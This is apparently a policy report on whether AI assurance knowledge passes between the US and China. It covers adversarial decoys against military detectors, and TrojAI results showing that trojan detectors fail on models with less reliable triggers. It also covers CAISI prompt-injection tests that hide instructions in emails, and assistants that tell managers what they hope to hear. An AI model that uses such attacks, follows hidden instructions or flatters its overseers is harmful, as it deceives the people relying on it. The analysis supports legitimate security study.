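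Outside SC 42, the evidence on China mostly concerns access. In September 2026 EASA presented its approach in Kuala Lumpur to a conference of aviation authorities from the Asia-Pacific, a region that includes China. In its four-page paper for the meeting, EASA (2026) condensed its guidance into questions a regulator might ask a developer, such as what the system should not be used for and how it would detect that its performance was getting worse. EASA also offered technical exchanges and said it was not asking anyone to copy its model unchanged.

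This was a mild form of deliberate sharing. Almost everything in it was already public, but it was still useful because a regulator with no AI specialists could start asking the questions the next morning, which nobody could do with 283 pages of guidance. EASA also warned that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and that people may trust a system too much or too little. A staff officer who had read PLA Daily on flattering chatbots would find in the paper what to ask about next, including training, alerts and the means to override the system.

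None of this shows that Chinese aircraft makers, or the Chinese military offices that decide whether aircraft are safe to fly, have used the material. COMAC, the state company that builds the C919 airliner, has sought EASA's approval for the plane, so some Chinese engineers have worked with European certifiers, though not necessarily on machine learning.

The research behind civil aviation guidance overlaps with military needs. *LARD 2.0* (2026) presents a new version of the public dataset of landing pictures used in this field. The earlier work it cites includes runway detectors for fixed-wing drones and a system for landing them without satellite navigation, as they would have to do if an enemy jammed the signals. Helicopter engineers have a similar interest. In *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) list seeing in poor visibility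 among the problems that machine learning might solve and that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

### When somebody wants the landing to fail

Civil guidance mostly deals with hazards like fog, which don't adapt to a detector's weaknesses. An enemy can study the detector and exploit them, so an air force that followed the guidance faithfully could still field a system that an enemy defeats within a week.

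The guidance covers attackers only briefly. EASA's Issue 02 has a section of about three pages on information security, compared with about 38 pages on learning assurance. The first issue of ARP6983 / ED-324 leaves information security out. The joint committee approved a subgroup on the subject only in July 2025, and a month later the subgroup was still writing its terms of reference. Its work will be about keeping civil aircraft and air traffic systems safe, so it will probably deal more with people who tamper with the software or the training data than with an army that rearranges what is on the ground under the aircraft.

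The argument fails in several places when there is an enemy. The runway detector's operating conditions are clear daylight and a fully visible runway. An airline can accept these limits because a pilot who meets fog can take over or go elsewhere. A military drone may have no pilot and nowhere else to land, and an enemy will lay smoke because it falls outside those conditions.

The 3/*n* limit also fails against an enemy, because it holds only for pictures that turn up by chance, in the same proportions as in the tests. If the detector is wrong about one picture in 1,000, an airliner will rarely meet that picture. But an enemy who has a copy of the detector can try 5,000 designs for a decoy runway on a computer. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of fooling the detector, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99 per cent. The enemy will build a design that succeeds, or more sensibly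 several, since one that works on a computer may not work outdoors, as the wrapped Peugeot showed.

Monitors give an attacker another target. If a drone breaks off its approach whenever its monitor detects something unfamiliar, an enemy can keep it from landing without fooling the detector. A few strange patterns beside the runway might keep the drone circling until it runs out of fuel. In civil aviation, a false alarm wastes time and fuel, and most designers will accept more of them in exchange for fewer missed errors. Military designers can't make that trade so easily, because an enemy can trigger false alarms deliberately.

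Published work on adversarial machine learning fills part of the gap. LARD 2.0 cites a paper on adversarial training for runway detection. An air force with good engineers could follow EASA's sequence of checks but replace the random test with a search for the worst case, using attacks from the research literature. It would then have to decide how long to search, which attacks an enemy could carry out, and what the drone should do when a monitor raises an alarm. Civil regulators have had little reason to answer those questions.

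A government that wanted to add to the public material could start with what a drone does when a monitor goes off. That procedure is fairly safe to disclose, but an account of how testers searched for the detector's weak points would show a rival where the testers didn't look.

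## What military assurance knowledge stays unpublished

Manuals and standards describe what evidence a tester should collect, but armed forces rarely publish that evidence. A Chinese engineer who has read every Pentagon guidebook on testing AI still doesn't know how often any American drone missed its target. Only a government could publish that kind of information, but much of it would help an enemy beat the weapon.

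### Six kinds of record

| Record | Why a military withholds it | Lesson that might be safe to pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rates of fielded systems | An enemy could work out how many decoys to build | How testers count failures |
| Sensor and target signature data | An enemy could copy a signature or hide it | How many pictures, from which seasons, a detector needed |
| Operational test results | They show in which conditions to attack | Which conditions belong in every trial |
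| Red-team findings on a weapon | They are close to instructions for an attack | Very little until the owner has fixed the fault |
| Thresholds for relying on a system | An enemy would know how far to push a score | Who sets the threshold, and on what evidence |
| Accident investigations | They reveal faults, and witnesses may talk only in confidence | The general cause and the remedy |

Signature data records how an object looks to a sensor, such as the heat a tank gives off from each side or the radar echo of its turret. An army needs this data to train a detector, and an enemy could use it to build a decoy with a matching echo. Armies also hide the data they hold on other countries' vehicles, because if a detailed heat image of a Chinese tank were published, Beijing would learn that somebody had got close to one.

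A decision threshold is more useful to an enemy than it looks. Suppose officers may order a strike only if the drone's model gives "tank" a score of at least 0.90. An enemy who knows this needs only a pattern that lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.89. Without that figure, the enemy would have to aim for a much lower score to be safe.

A red team attacks its own side's system to find weak points, and its findings are the hardest to make safe to publish. If the team learned that a lamp at a certain angle blinds the drone, even the advice "test your drones with lamps" would reveal most of the secret. The finding loses much of its value once every drone has the corrected software.

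Accident reports are easier to divide into public and confidential parts. After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds a safety investigation, which keeps witness statements confidential so that people will speak freely, and a separate accident investigation, whose report it can release. This arrangement works less well for AI than for a mechanical failure such as a cracked turbine blade, because the cause of an AI accident may be an input that an enemy could recreate.

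Removing the details that reveal a weakness from a test record often leaves little to learn from it. Suppose a record shows that a drone missed 14 of 20 tanks in snow under a low sun because nearly all its training pictures came from summer. Without the drone, the numbers and the conditions, the record offers only the advice to train on pictures from every season. That advice is safe to share, but it is already in print.

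Totals across many systems keep more of their value. If a government disclosed that 22 of its last 40 serious AI failures came from gaps in the training data and three from deliberate deception, a rival would learn where to spend its testing budget without learning how to defeat any particular drone. The disclosure would still carry some risk, because the rival would also learn something about how often deception works. Universities could not publish those figures because they don't have the records.

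### Where the line runs in American practice

American agencies publish much more about how AI methods fail than about how particular weapons fail. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD). DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's releases, including a virtual platform for repeatable tests of defences, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of images for studying physical patches that fool object detectors, and sample defences, called "test dummies", on which researchers can practise. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the Pentagon's AI office had received some of the programme's tools.

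The intelligence agencies have been similarly open about hidden triggers. In this research, a trojan is a fault that someone deliberately hid in a model. The tank-finding drone might work well until a tank crew paints a yellow diamond on their turret, and then report the tank as a lorry. IARPA, the agencies' research arm, announced a programme on trojans, called TrojAI, in 2019 and published the final report in January 2026. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways to find a trojan. One looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights. The other works backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger, which takes more computing but did better as models grew.

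Reese and colleagues also describe what failed. Nobody can yet remove a trojan and be certain that the model is clean. In one test on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly. But when the testers tried them on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably, the worst detector did about as well as guessing. The sample was small, and in an earlier round with smaller models the detectors lost little accuracy. Still, someone who wants to plant a trojan can read this and choose a less reliable trigger. IARPA could presumably accept the risk of publishing it because the models existed only for the programme and no weapon depended on them.

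TrojAI also withheld some material to keep its tests valid rather than to keep it from enemies. Teams sent their detectors to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet. Reese and colleagues report that detectors easily overfitted to the models they were trained on, so publishing the test models beforehand would have spoiled the test. Any military that wants to keep its tests of suppliers valid has the same reason to withhold its test material.

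Publication restrictions begin when red teams work on military equipment. In March 2025 DARPA presented a programme to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic exercises, first a self-driving ground vehicle and then a drone. The public slides, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), mark two "tear lines" in the programme, one for classified work and one for controlled unclassified information (CUI).

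Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits officials to protect. Reading it requires a lawful government purpose but no security clearance, and officials can add limits such as excluding foreigners. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that a permanent resident could work on some of the programme, but not on the CUI or classified parts.

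The slides give the formula for scoring the red team, *R* = 1/(*aP* + *bT* + *cC*). For the ground vehicle, *P* is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, adjusted to a common scale, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* add up to one. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 5, *P* is 0.25. With *T* at 0.5, *C* at 0.3 and equal weights, *R* is about 2.9. A rival can copy the formula for its own trials, but the attack itself is worth hiding. So is a high *R*, because a rival could infer from it that a cheap attack exists.

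### Harmless facts in combination

For 25 years the Pentagon also published faults in named weapons, though in less detail. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983. The office assesses whether major weapons work in realistic conditions and summarises the results in an annual report. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has separate entries for dozens of programmes, including seven pages on the F-35 fighter.

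On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to all these reports. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the department argued that adversaries could use AI to "compile disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American vulnerabilities. The reports are now on a network that requires a military access card.

This is the reasoning behind classification by compilation. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something sensitive enough to classify that none of them reveals separately.

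Several documents can together reveal a weakness that none of them states. Suppose a contract notice says that a drone's camera takes pictures 4,000 pixels wide, and a press release says that each picture covers a strip one kilometre across. Each pixel then covers 25 centimetres. If a test report says that the detector is unreliable on vehicles less than 20 pixels long, a reader can work out that the drone tends to miss vehicles shorter than 5 metres, and that the crew of a 7-metre tank might escape detection by hiding the back 2.5 metres under a net.

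The Pentagon is right that AI makes scattered facts easier to combine. An analyst would need months to cross-check 25 annual reports against contracts and press releases, and a language model can do much of it in an afternoon, so facts that were once safe because they were scattered may no longer be. But it is hard to decide what to withhold, since almost any fact about a weapon could reveal something when combined with others. The executive order at least requires an official to identify what the combination reveals beyond the separate facts. The department hasn't done this publicly for the test reports, which were all unclassified.

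The removal also does little to stop a rival that planned ahead, because foreign intelligence services had years to download the old reports. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found on 17 August that anyone with the address could still open many of the files, and it put copies on its own site. POGO argues that the removal appears to break two laws, one requiring a version of the annual report that needs no safeguarding and another requiring the department to post its reports to Congress online. The department says it removed the reports to strengthen operational security.

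Under President Biden, the Pentagon wanted to mark the reports as controlled unclassified information (CUI) but gave up after public criticism, according to Responsible Statecraft.

### A smaller testing office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, citing an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential work (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that May to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The land warfare group fell from 19 posts to 4 and has regained only one.

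Other sources give different figures for the initial staffing. The Office of Senator Warren (2026), also relying on GAO's review, gives 126 authorised posts, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilians. Vacant posts may explain some of the gap.

The number of programmes that DOT&E oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. As of February 2026, its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts in a fast-track route for new weapons, according to Senator Warren's office. A new AI-enabled system could easily take that route and never come under DOT&E oversight.

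GAO's findings are more troubling than the removal of the reports because they concern tests and assessments that may never happen. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's warning about weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". Such faults would not appear in any report, whether it was kept from China or shared with it.

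Even people who need existing test data can lose access to it. A contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, manages the raw data, and the reorganisation ended its staff's support for DOT&E. Some DOT&E officers told GAO they then lacked access to the central data for about two months. GAO asked whether the department needs its own repository.

### What the PLA publishes about its own tests

China does not appear to publish a counterpart to the DOT&E report. In 2022 Chinese state media summarised new military regulations on testing equipment, which set out performance tests, then operational trials, then checks on equipment in service. Outsiders therefore know the stages of the PLA's formal testing process, but they don't know the results.

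Chinese law also covers material between open and secret. The revised state secrets law, in force since May 2024, requires government bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do some harm if leaked. It also requires tighter control of data that becomes a state secret when combined. These rules closely resemble CUI and classification by compilation, so Chinese officials would probably understand the American restrictions well.

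PLA newspapers describe failures in exercises, such as the one with decoy guns at Zhurihe, but readers did not learn how many decoys there were in that exercise, which software the losing force used, or whether the organisers had arranged the outcome to teach a lesson. Without those details, outsiders cannot work out a failure rate. Those who need a number have to assume one, as Chen did for the simulated air raid.

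Purchase notices might reveal more. If a PLA notice required a drone to find 90 per cent of vehicles in fog before acceptance, outsiders would know the test condition and the pass mark, but not how the drone performed. The absence of such a notice would prove little, because the requirement could be in a classified annex.

US military testing is easier to study from public sources than China's. A Chinese analyst can look up how many civilian posts the Pentagon's test office has for land warfare, but an American analyst can't find the equivalent for the PLA, and so can't easily tell whether the PLA tests well in secret or doesn't test.

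### How much is there to hide?

The amount a military publishes about AI failures is not a reliable guide to how much it keeps secret. A military with a thousand secret reports would publish none of them, so its public record would look the same as that of a military with no reports. Only evidence that would differ between these two cases can help estimate what is hidden.

Insiders have described gaps in military AI security. Bastian writes in his slides that "Operational AI red-teaming does not exist" in the Pentagon. He lists four gaps: no adequate tools, no established procedures, no testing ground for attacks that combine physical, cyber and digital methods, and no proper guidelines for certifying red teams. DARPA describes the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems as "largely unknown".

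Bastian was inviting bids for a programme to fill those gaps, so he had a reason to make them look wide. He also couldn't have mentioned a secret programme in slides that DARPA had cleared for the public. His statement is therefore some evidence that the secret stock is small, but it isn't conclusive. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50 per cent estimate that the stock is small. If Bastian had a 90 per cent chance of making the statement with a small stock and a 30 per cent chance with a large one, the estimate should rise to 75 per cent. If the chance with a large stock was 60 per cent, the estimate should rise only to 60 per cent.

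The research that agencies fund is another clue to what they already know. If American intelligence had already had a reliable way to find and remove trojans, it would have had less reason to spend years on an open programme that ended without solving removal. This too is only moderate evidence, because one agency may not know what another has.

The number of testers also limits how much they can have found. DOT&E had about three programmes for each civilian post before the cuts and nearly four by January 2026, if its list of programmes stayed the same. These ratios exclude its military staff and the armed services' own testers, who run most of the trials. But the 2025 annual report still lists AI among the fields that the Pentagon's test ranges and workforce have to prepare for.

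The Pentagon must hold a lot of unpublished ordinary test data on missiles, radars and aircraft, including some with AI components, but in early 2025 it probably knew little about how fielded AI behaves when an enemy attacks it. An American official who offered to share red-team findings with Beijing then might have had little to share. That could change quickly, because DARPA planned eight experiments over two years. Their findings on the ground vehicle and the drone would belong behind the tear lines.

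## Whether assurance can be learned from documents

If the Pentagon gave a rival all its test records, the rival's testers would have the data but perhaps not the judgement of the people who collected it. That judgement is largely tacit knowledge, which is hard to pass on even when nobody is keeping it secret. The score at which officers may order a strike is a secret, but a rival who read it in a document would know all of it. A tester who suspects that a score of 98 per cent is a mistake may be free to explain why, but will probably leave out most of the experience behind the suspicion.

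A government can release a secret by signing an order, but to pass on a skill it usually has to let people work together, which can also expose secrets. Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists pick up by visiting one another's laboratories. The first is tricks that the hosts had kept to themselves or that journals had no room to print. Scientists pick up the other four from one another even when nobody is hiding anything.

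### Lasers, sapphires and bombs

In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins began studying scientists who were trying to build a new type of carbon dioxide laser. Journals carried good instructions, but Collins recalls in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that nobody got the laser to work without first spending time in a laboratory that already had one. People who worked from the circuit diagram put the capacitor on the bench because it was heavy, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to fire. Those who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Once somebody understands the problem, they can explain it in one sentence, so tacit knowledge can become explicit.

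The sapphire case took longer. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away very slowly. They measured this with the quality factor and reported values as high as 400 million, while Western laboratories could not get past about 50 million. In 1998 a Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, without success. The team measured more than 100 million when the physicist returned in June 1999. The Moscow group had already published advice to put a film of fat, such as pork fat, where the supporting thread touched the crystal, but the exact amount can't be put into words. The Glasgow team thought they had mainly learned patience. They used to accept a reading after getting it several times in a morning, whereas the Russian physicist would make tiny adjustments for days before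 believing one. An Australian group reported matching the Moscow result independently a month later, so a visit was not the only way to do it.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi's 1995 study of tacit knowledge in nuclear weapon design, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), draws on interviews with nearly 50 current and former laboratory staff. Designers used computer programs to predict explosions, but the programs left out some of the physics, and a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield counted as pretty good. Designers filled the gap with judgement, which took a newcomer about five years to develop to a useful level. One designer tried to put all of that judgement into a classified textbook and could not. Secrecy can't explain the failure, because the book's readers would have had clearances.

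Some of this judgement was assurance work. Factories reported nicked or scratched parts to the laboratories because discarding or fully testing every one would have cost too much. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory reviewed 150 to 200 such cases a month for each weapon system to decide whether the damage mattered.

The history of the bomb gives mixed support. Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build their copy, slightly longer than the original project. But as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, other countries' first tests all seem to have worked. Some of the testimony about judgement also came from people who were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes a secret experiment at Livermore in which three young physicists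 with no weapons experience designed a bomb from unclassified information, though they did not have to build it. The historian Dennis concludes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that a programme without tacit knowledge will probably fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but not stop.

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, extend the argument to modern conventional weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software and the F-35 on 5.6 million. More parts can interfere with one another in more ways, and the people who have learned to make them work together often cannot explain all their choices. Gilli and Gilli also argue that a country needs radars, wind tunnels, test pilots with combat experience, and specialists to interpret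 test results. Their main modern case, China's attempt to match the American F-22, is good evidence of a delay, but it ends in 2018, and China has had eight more years to practise since then.

### What a test team has to judge

The tank-finding drone's testers may have 300 flights to spread over 100,000 combinations of conditions. They can learn from a guidebook that they should choose representative combinations, but they have to decide which ones those are. Suppose the trial crew wipes the camera lens before every flight but leaves this out of the report because nobody thinks of it as part of the test. A foreign team that copies the trial from the report and leaves the lens dusty will get a worse score without knowing why. Troops who later fly the drone with a dusty lens will also get worse results without knowing why.

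Testers also have to decide whether a failure is a fluke. Suppose the drone is supposed to find 90 per cent of tanks and misses three in 20 flights. A drone that exactly meets that standard would miss three or more about a third of the time, so the misses prove little. But all three missed tanks stood beside a hedge. If the testers recorded 20 features of each flight, and each was present in about half the flights, there is a 93 per cent chance that at least one feature would be present in all three misses by luck. A textbook would recommend flying again beside hedges, but the team can't run more flights for every coincidence. An experienced tester would check the hedge before the day of the week, because a hedge can break up a tank's outline.

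Testers then have to know when to stop. A drone that finds only 80 per cent of tanks has a 21 per cent chance of passing a test that requires 18 out of 20. If its makers may make trivial changes and take the test up to five times, the chance of at least one pass rises to 68 per cent. The sapphire experimenters could reasonably keep going until they got a high reading, because most mistakes in that experiment made the reading too low. In a weapon trial, luck can also make the score too high, so testers have to keep looking for failures after a good result. It is easy to limit the number of attempts by rule, but harder to decide whether a change was trivial or produced a new system that deserves a new test.

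Laser builders could tell when they were wrong, because a working laser of Collins's type could make the laboratory wall smoke. Soviet bomb designers could also learn by trial and error, since a bomb either exploded or fizzled. But physicists disagreed about whether early gravitational-wave detectors had anything to detect, so they couldn't agree on whether a detector worked. Assurance is more like the detector case, because peacetime testers cannot observe how a drone will fail in war. An inexperienced test team may therefore go on making the same mistake for years.

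### Permission to say no

Somebody must also be able to reject the drone, and that depends less on skill than on the organisation. Even a skilled tester can't improve safety if the general ignores bad reports. An army needs testers who don't answer to the people whose system they are testing, and engineers who can report a failure without losing a promotion.

A rule about independence is easy to publish and read, but the cuts of 2025 weakened the Pentagon's independent testing office without changing the testing manuals. Candour is harder to learn from a document. One Livermore designer told the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson that perhaps one proposal in 20 reached the test schedule, and described seeing men in tears at the response to their proposals. Younger designers presumably learned how blunt to be by sitting through reviews of these proposals. Collins later argued that a significant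 part of tacit knowledge belongs to groups rather than individuals, as Taber (2013) explains in a review of his book. If so, a tester who visits another organisation can see how it handles bad news but can't bring back the knowledge that its members hold as a group.

### Code, Chinese researchers and AI assistants

Software is much easier to pass on than a laser. Code runs the same way anywhere, and it includes details that its writers forgot to mention. Collins himself lists "turnkey" packaging among the ways that a difficult experiment becomes routine. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the method for copying DNA. At first each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Published toolboxes of attacks and defences similarly help make robustness tests routine.

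The political scientist Horowitz considered whether AI's commercial origins would spread its military uses quickly or whether armies would find commercial AI harder to adapt than many expected. The evidence on camouflage supports both possibilities. PLA researchers could reproduce an American pattern, but running the code alone would not have shown how much less effective such camouflage can be on a real car.

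China also publishes so much on adversarial machine learning that many of its researchers surely know, without American instruction, when a result looks too good. But the officers and engineers who accept weapons for service are a different group, and Gilli and Gilli argue that civilian skills no longer transfer easily to military work. It is unclear how many civilian researchers ever move into military testing.

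AI assistants further weaken the case that assurance depends on tacit knowledge. They can read the guidebooks, write and run the test code, and explain the results to a beginner. They can also help a great deal with what Collins calls "mismatched salience", where the expert doesn't realise what needs saying and the novice doesn't know what to ask. For example, an assistant can list 50 questions to ask about a trial, such as whether anyone wiped the lens. It can't look up what nobody has recorded, but it might find the answer by experiment if someone gives it enough test flights.

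An assistant may also tell a programme manager what they hope to hear, that the three misses were a fluke. Human experts do this too, which is one reason to keep testers independent. An army that replaced its testers with an assistant under the manager's control would lose that protection.

No one appears to have published a study of how far AI can replace experienced military testers, though one would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could plant ten faults in the records of a drone trial and give the records to three groups of novices. All three groups would have a guidebook, but the second would also have an AI assistant and the third an experienced tester. If the second group found as many faults as the third, there would be much less reason to arrange visits to teach skill.

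### What Chinese defence experts complain about

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on 59 that discuss obstacles to it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers or researchers in the defence industry wrote 16.

| Complaint | What would help |
|---|---|
| Neural networks are hard to explain, and adversarial examples fool them | Research that nobody has finished |
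| Some military data stays on paper, and the services struggle to share what they have | Orders, money and clerks |
| China has not fought a war for over four decades, and exercises are milder than combat | Better exercises and simulations, up to a point |
| Tests of AI-enabled weapons are expensive | Money |
| Standards for testing such weapons are lacking | Agreement among the services and their suppliers |

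American testers could supply little of this by explaining their methods. They could help most with standards, but Chinese experts can already read foreign standards and help write some of them. The Chinese experts lack a standard that the PLA and its suppliers all use. The authors also understood the dangers well. Years before PLA Daily warned about flattering chatbots, they worried about misidentified civilians, attacks on friendly forces and soldiers who rely too much on a machine.

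This suggests that the PLA's main obstacles are data and institutions, but there are good reasons to doubt it. The articles also raise workforce problems, which Bresnick did not analyse, so the table can't show whether the PLA is short of skilled testers. Bresnick warns of self-censorship, and writers can presumably criticise paper records more safely than a general who overrules testers. Many authors would not have known about secret systems. Bresnick also treated some recommendations as signs of current weakness, which may make the PLA look worse than it is.

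More recent purchase requests raise a different worry. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants AI systems that support decisions partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. An officer who needs such a system is badly placed to check its output. Most of the requests from 2023 and 2024 also had short timelines, often three to six months, so a drone ordered in April and delivered in September will not have been tested in snow. Probasco and colleagues interpret the short timelines as a sign of experimentation, which can be a good way to learn if somebody tests the system again before troops depend on it.

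### Papers, talks and visits

The best way to share assurance knowledge depends on what the rival lacks.

| What the rival lacks | Papers | Talks | Hands-on exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Enough, once someone releases it | Help to pick out what matters | Adds little |
| Skill | Help more if they report how hard a test was | Answer the questions people know to ask | Teaches the most |
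| Data and test ranges | Help only if they come with data | Add little | Helps while the visitors are on the host's range |
| Independence and candour | Describe the rules | May give leaders a reason to want honest tests | Shows the habits but can't install them |

Readers could learn more from papers if, as Collins suggests, scientists reported how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it still takes. A testing manual could similarly mention that a team needed 40 flights before it believed a result. That would warn a beginner against stopping after five and would reveal little if the manual did not name the weapon.

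Hands-on exchange may take longer than its advocates hope. The first two weeks of visits were not enough for the Glasgow physicists, and two weeks of trials with ordinary lorries might not be enough to train a competent test team.

But the Glasgow team believed the Russian results within days, because they saw how carefully the Russians worked, and kept trying through months of failure. Between rival governments, such trust could matter more than the skill. A Chinese general who suspects that the Americans skip their snow trials might change his mind if one of his own officers had watched American testers distrust a good score and fly again. He would still have to wonder whether the Americans had picked their most careful team for the visit.

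## What Chinese civilian safety research gives the United States

In the sapphire case, knowledge flowed west, from Moscow to the physicists in Glasgow. China publishes more papers than the United States on attacks against machine-learning models, though people arguing about AI assurance usually assume that China is the one learning. Chinese researchers also test AI systems and repair shared software, and Chinese companies release models that American officials can examine closely. The US government makes real use of the models, but Americans seem to use the papers much less.

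### What Chinese safety researchers work on

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, regularly surveys Chinese research on the safety of the most advanced models. In spring 2024, it counted nearly 15 papers a month and 11 key research groups. Its latest survey found 57 papers in April 2026 and 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about one paper in ten. The fourfold rise is approximate because a single month can be unusually busy, but a count of about 36 for June 2025 fits a steady climb.

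The 2024 survey found strong work on robustness, including on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals. Later work has moved towards testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks, and a follow-up report evaluated more than 20 models in seven risk areas, according to *Chinese AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse. Concordia also monitors models continuously. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control was stagnating. An American developer could use that finding to decide what to test next.

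The most directly useful Chinese contribution may be a patch for OpenClaw, an AI agent that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's computer. Researchers from CAICT (a government research institute), Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and published the patch, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The Beijing AI Safety Institute published a tool for auditing the agent's security. If OpenClaw's maintainers adopted the patch, every American who updated the software benefited without reading a Chinese paper. That could include American defence contractors, even though the Pentagon will not fund work with Shanghai Jiao Tong, which helped write the patch and is on the Section 1286 list.

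Chinese companies contribute less. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released since 2021. It found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine had such results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have run tests privately. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese companies as treating safety more as compliance than as research, which would give them little reason to publish.

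### What American testers learn from Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing commercial AI, downloads Chinese open-weight models and runs them on servers it controls. One of its tests measures whether an outsider can hijack an agent. The tester gives the agent an ordinary office task, such as sorting email, and hides an instruction in one of the messages, perhaps to send a password to a stranger. The score is how often the agent follows the hidden instruction.

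In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

Ten months later, a model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did much better. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers tried 31 published hijacking attacks with four malicious tasks, hiding the instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of task and hiding place, they picked the attack that worked best in a trial run and measured it on fresh cases. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. The testers also used a program that continually generates new attacks, though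 only for one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

This Chinese robustness result is fairly credible because CAISI, the American agency that measured it, had little reason to flatter a Chinese company. The US commerce secretary had presented CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". American researchers cannot tell from the scores how Z.ai made the model hard to hijack, but they can look for clues in the weights.

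CAISI also learned from the assessment that its results depended on how it tested the model. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 malicious chat requests about hacking, but it never refused when testers had it work as an agent on ten exploit-building tasks. A tester who used only the chat requests would have badly underestimated how readily the model helps with hacking. Jailbreaks often made the model's answers less detailed, so a tester who counted only whether it answered would have overestimated how well the jailbreaks worked.

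Comparisons with American models need some care because CAISI ran its safeguard tests on those models with the companies' filters switched on, whereas the downloaded GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards in its weights. Differences of a few points also mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on a test of building software exploits in CAISI's own report, and 24 per cent on the same test in a joint report with its British counterpart two weeks later.

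CAISI could have learned most of the lessons about testing from American models, but it can learn how Chinese models fail only by studying those models. That knowledge has military value because the PLA has asked for DeepSeek and GLM models by name. American testers can download models from the same families and look for hidden text that would disrupt a Chinese staff officer's AI assistant. An attack that works on the public version may still fail against a version that the PLA has adapted or put behind its own filters.

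CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 can also help the Chinese military. Z.ai had reported no results of its own for the model's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A PLA unit considering buying the model can read CAISI's results, which are assurance evidence that the US government paid to collect and then published for free.

### Who writes with whom, and who cites whom

China was the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers from 2017 to 2022. Whether it kept that lead is less certain, because Bucknall and colleagues left out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024. China's share of the work is small, since most American safety papers have no foreign author.

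China does not lead in every branch of safety research. In research on AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers with an American author. Of these, 13 (about 3 per cent) also had a Chinese author, compared with 29 that had a British one. Canada and Germany also ranked ahead of China.

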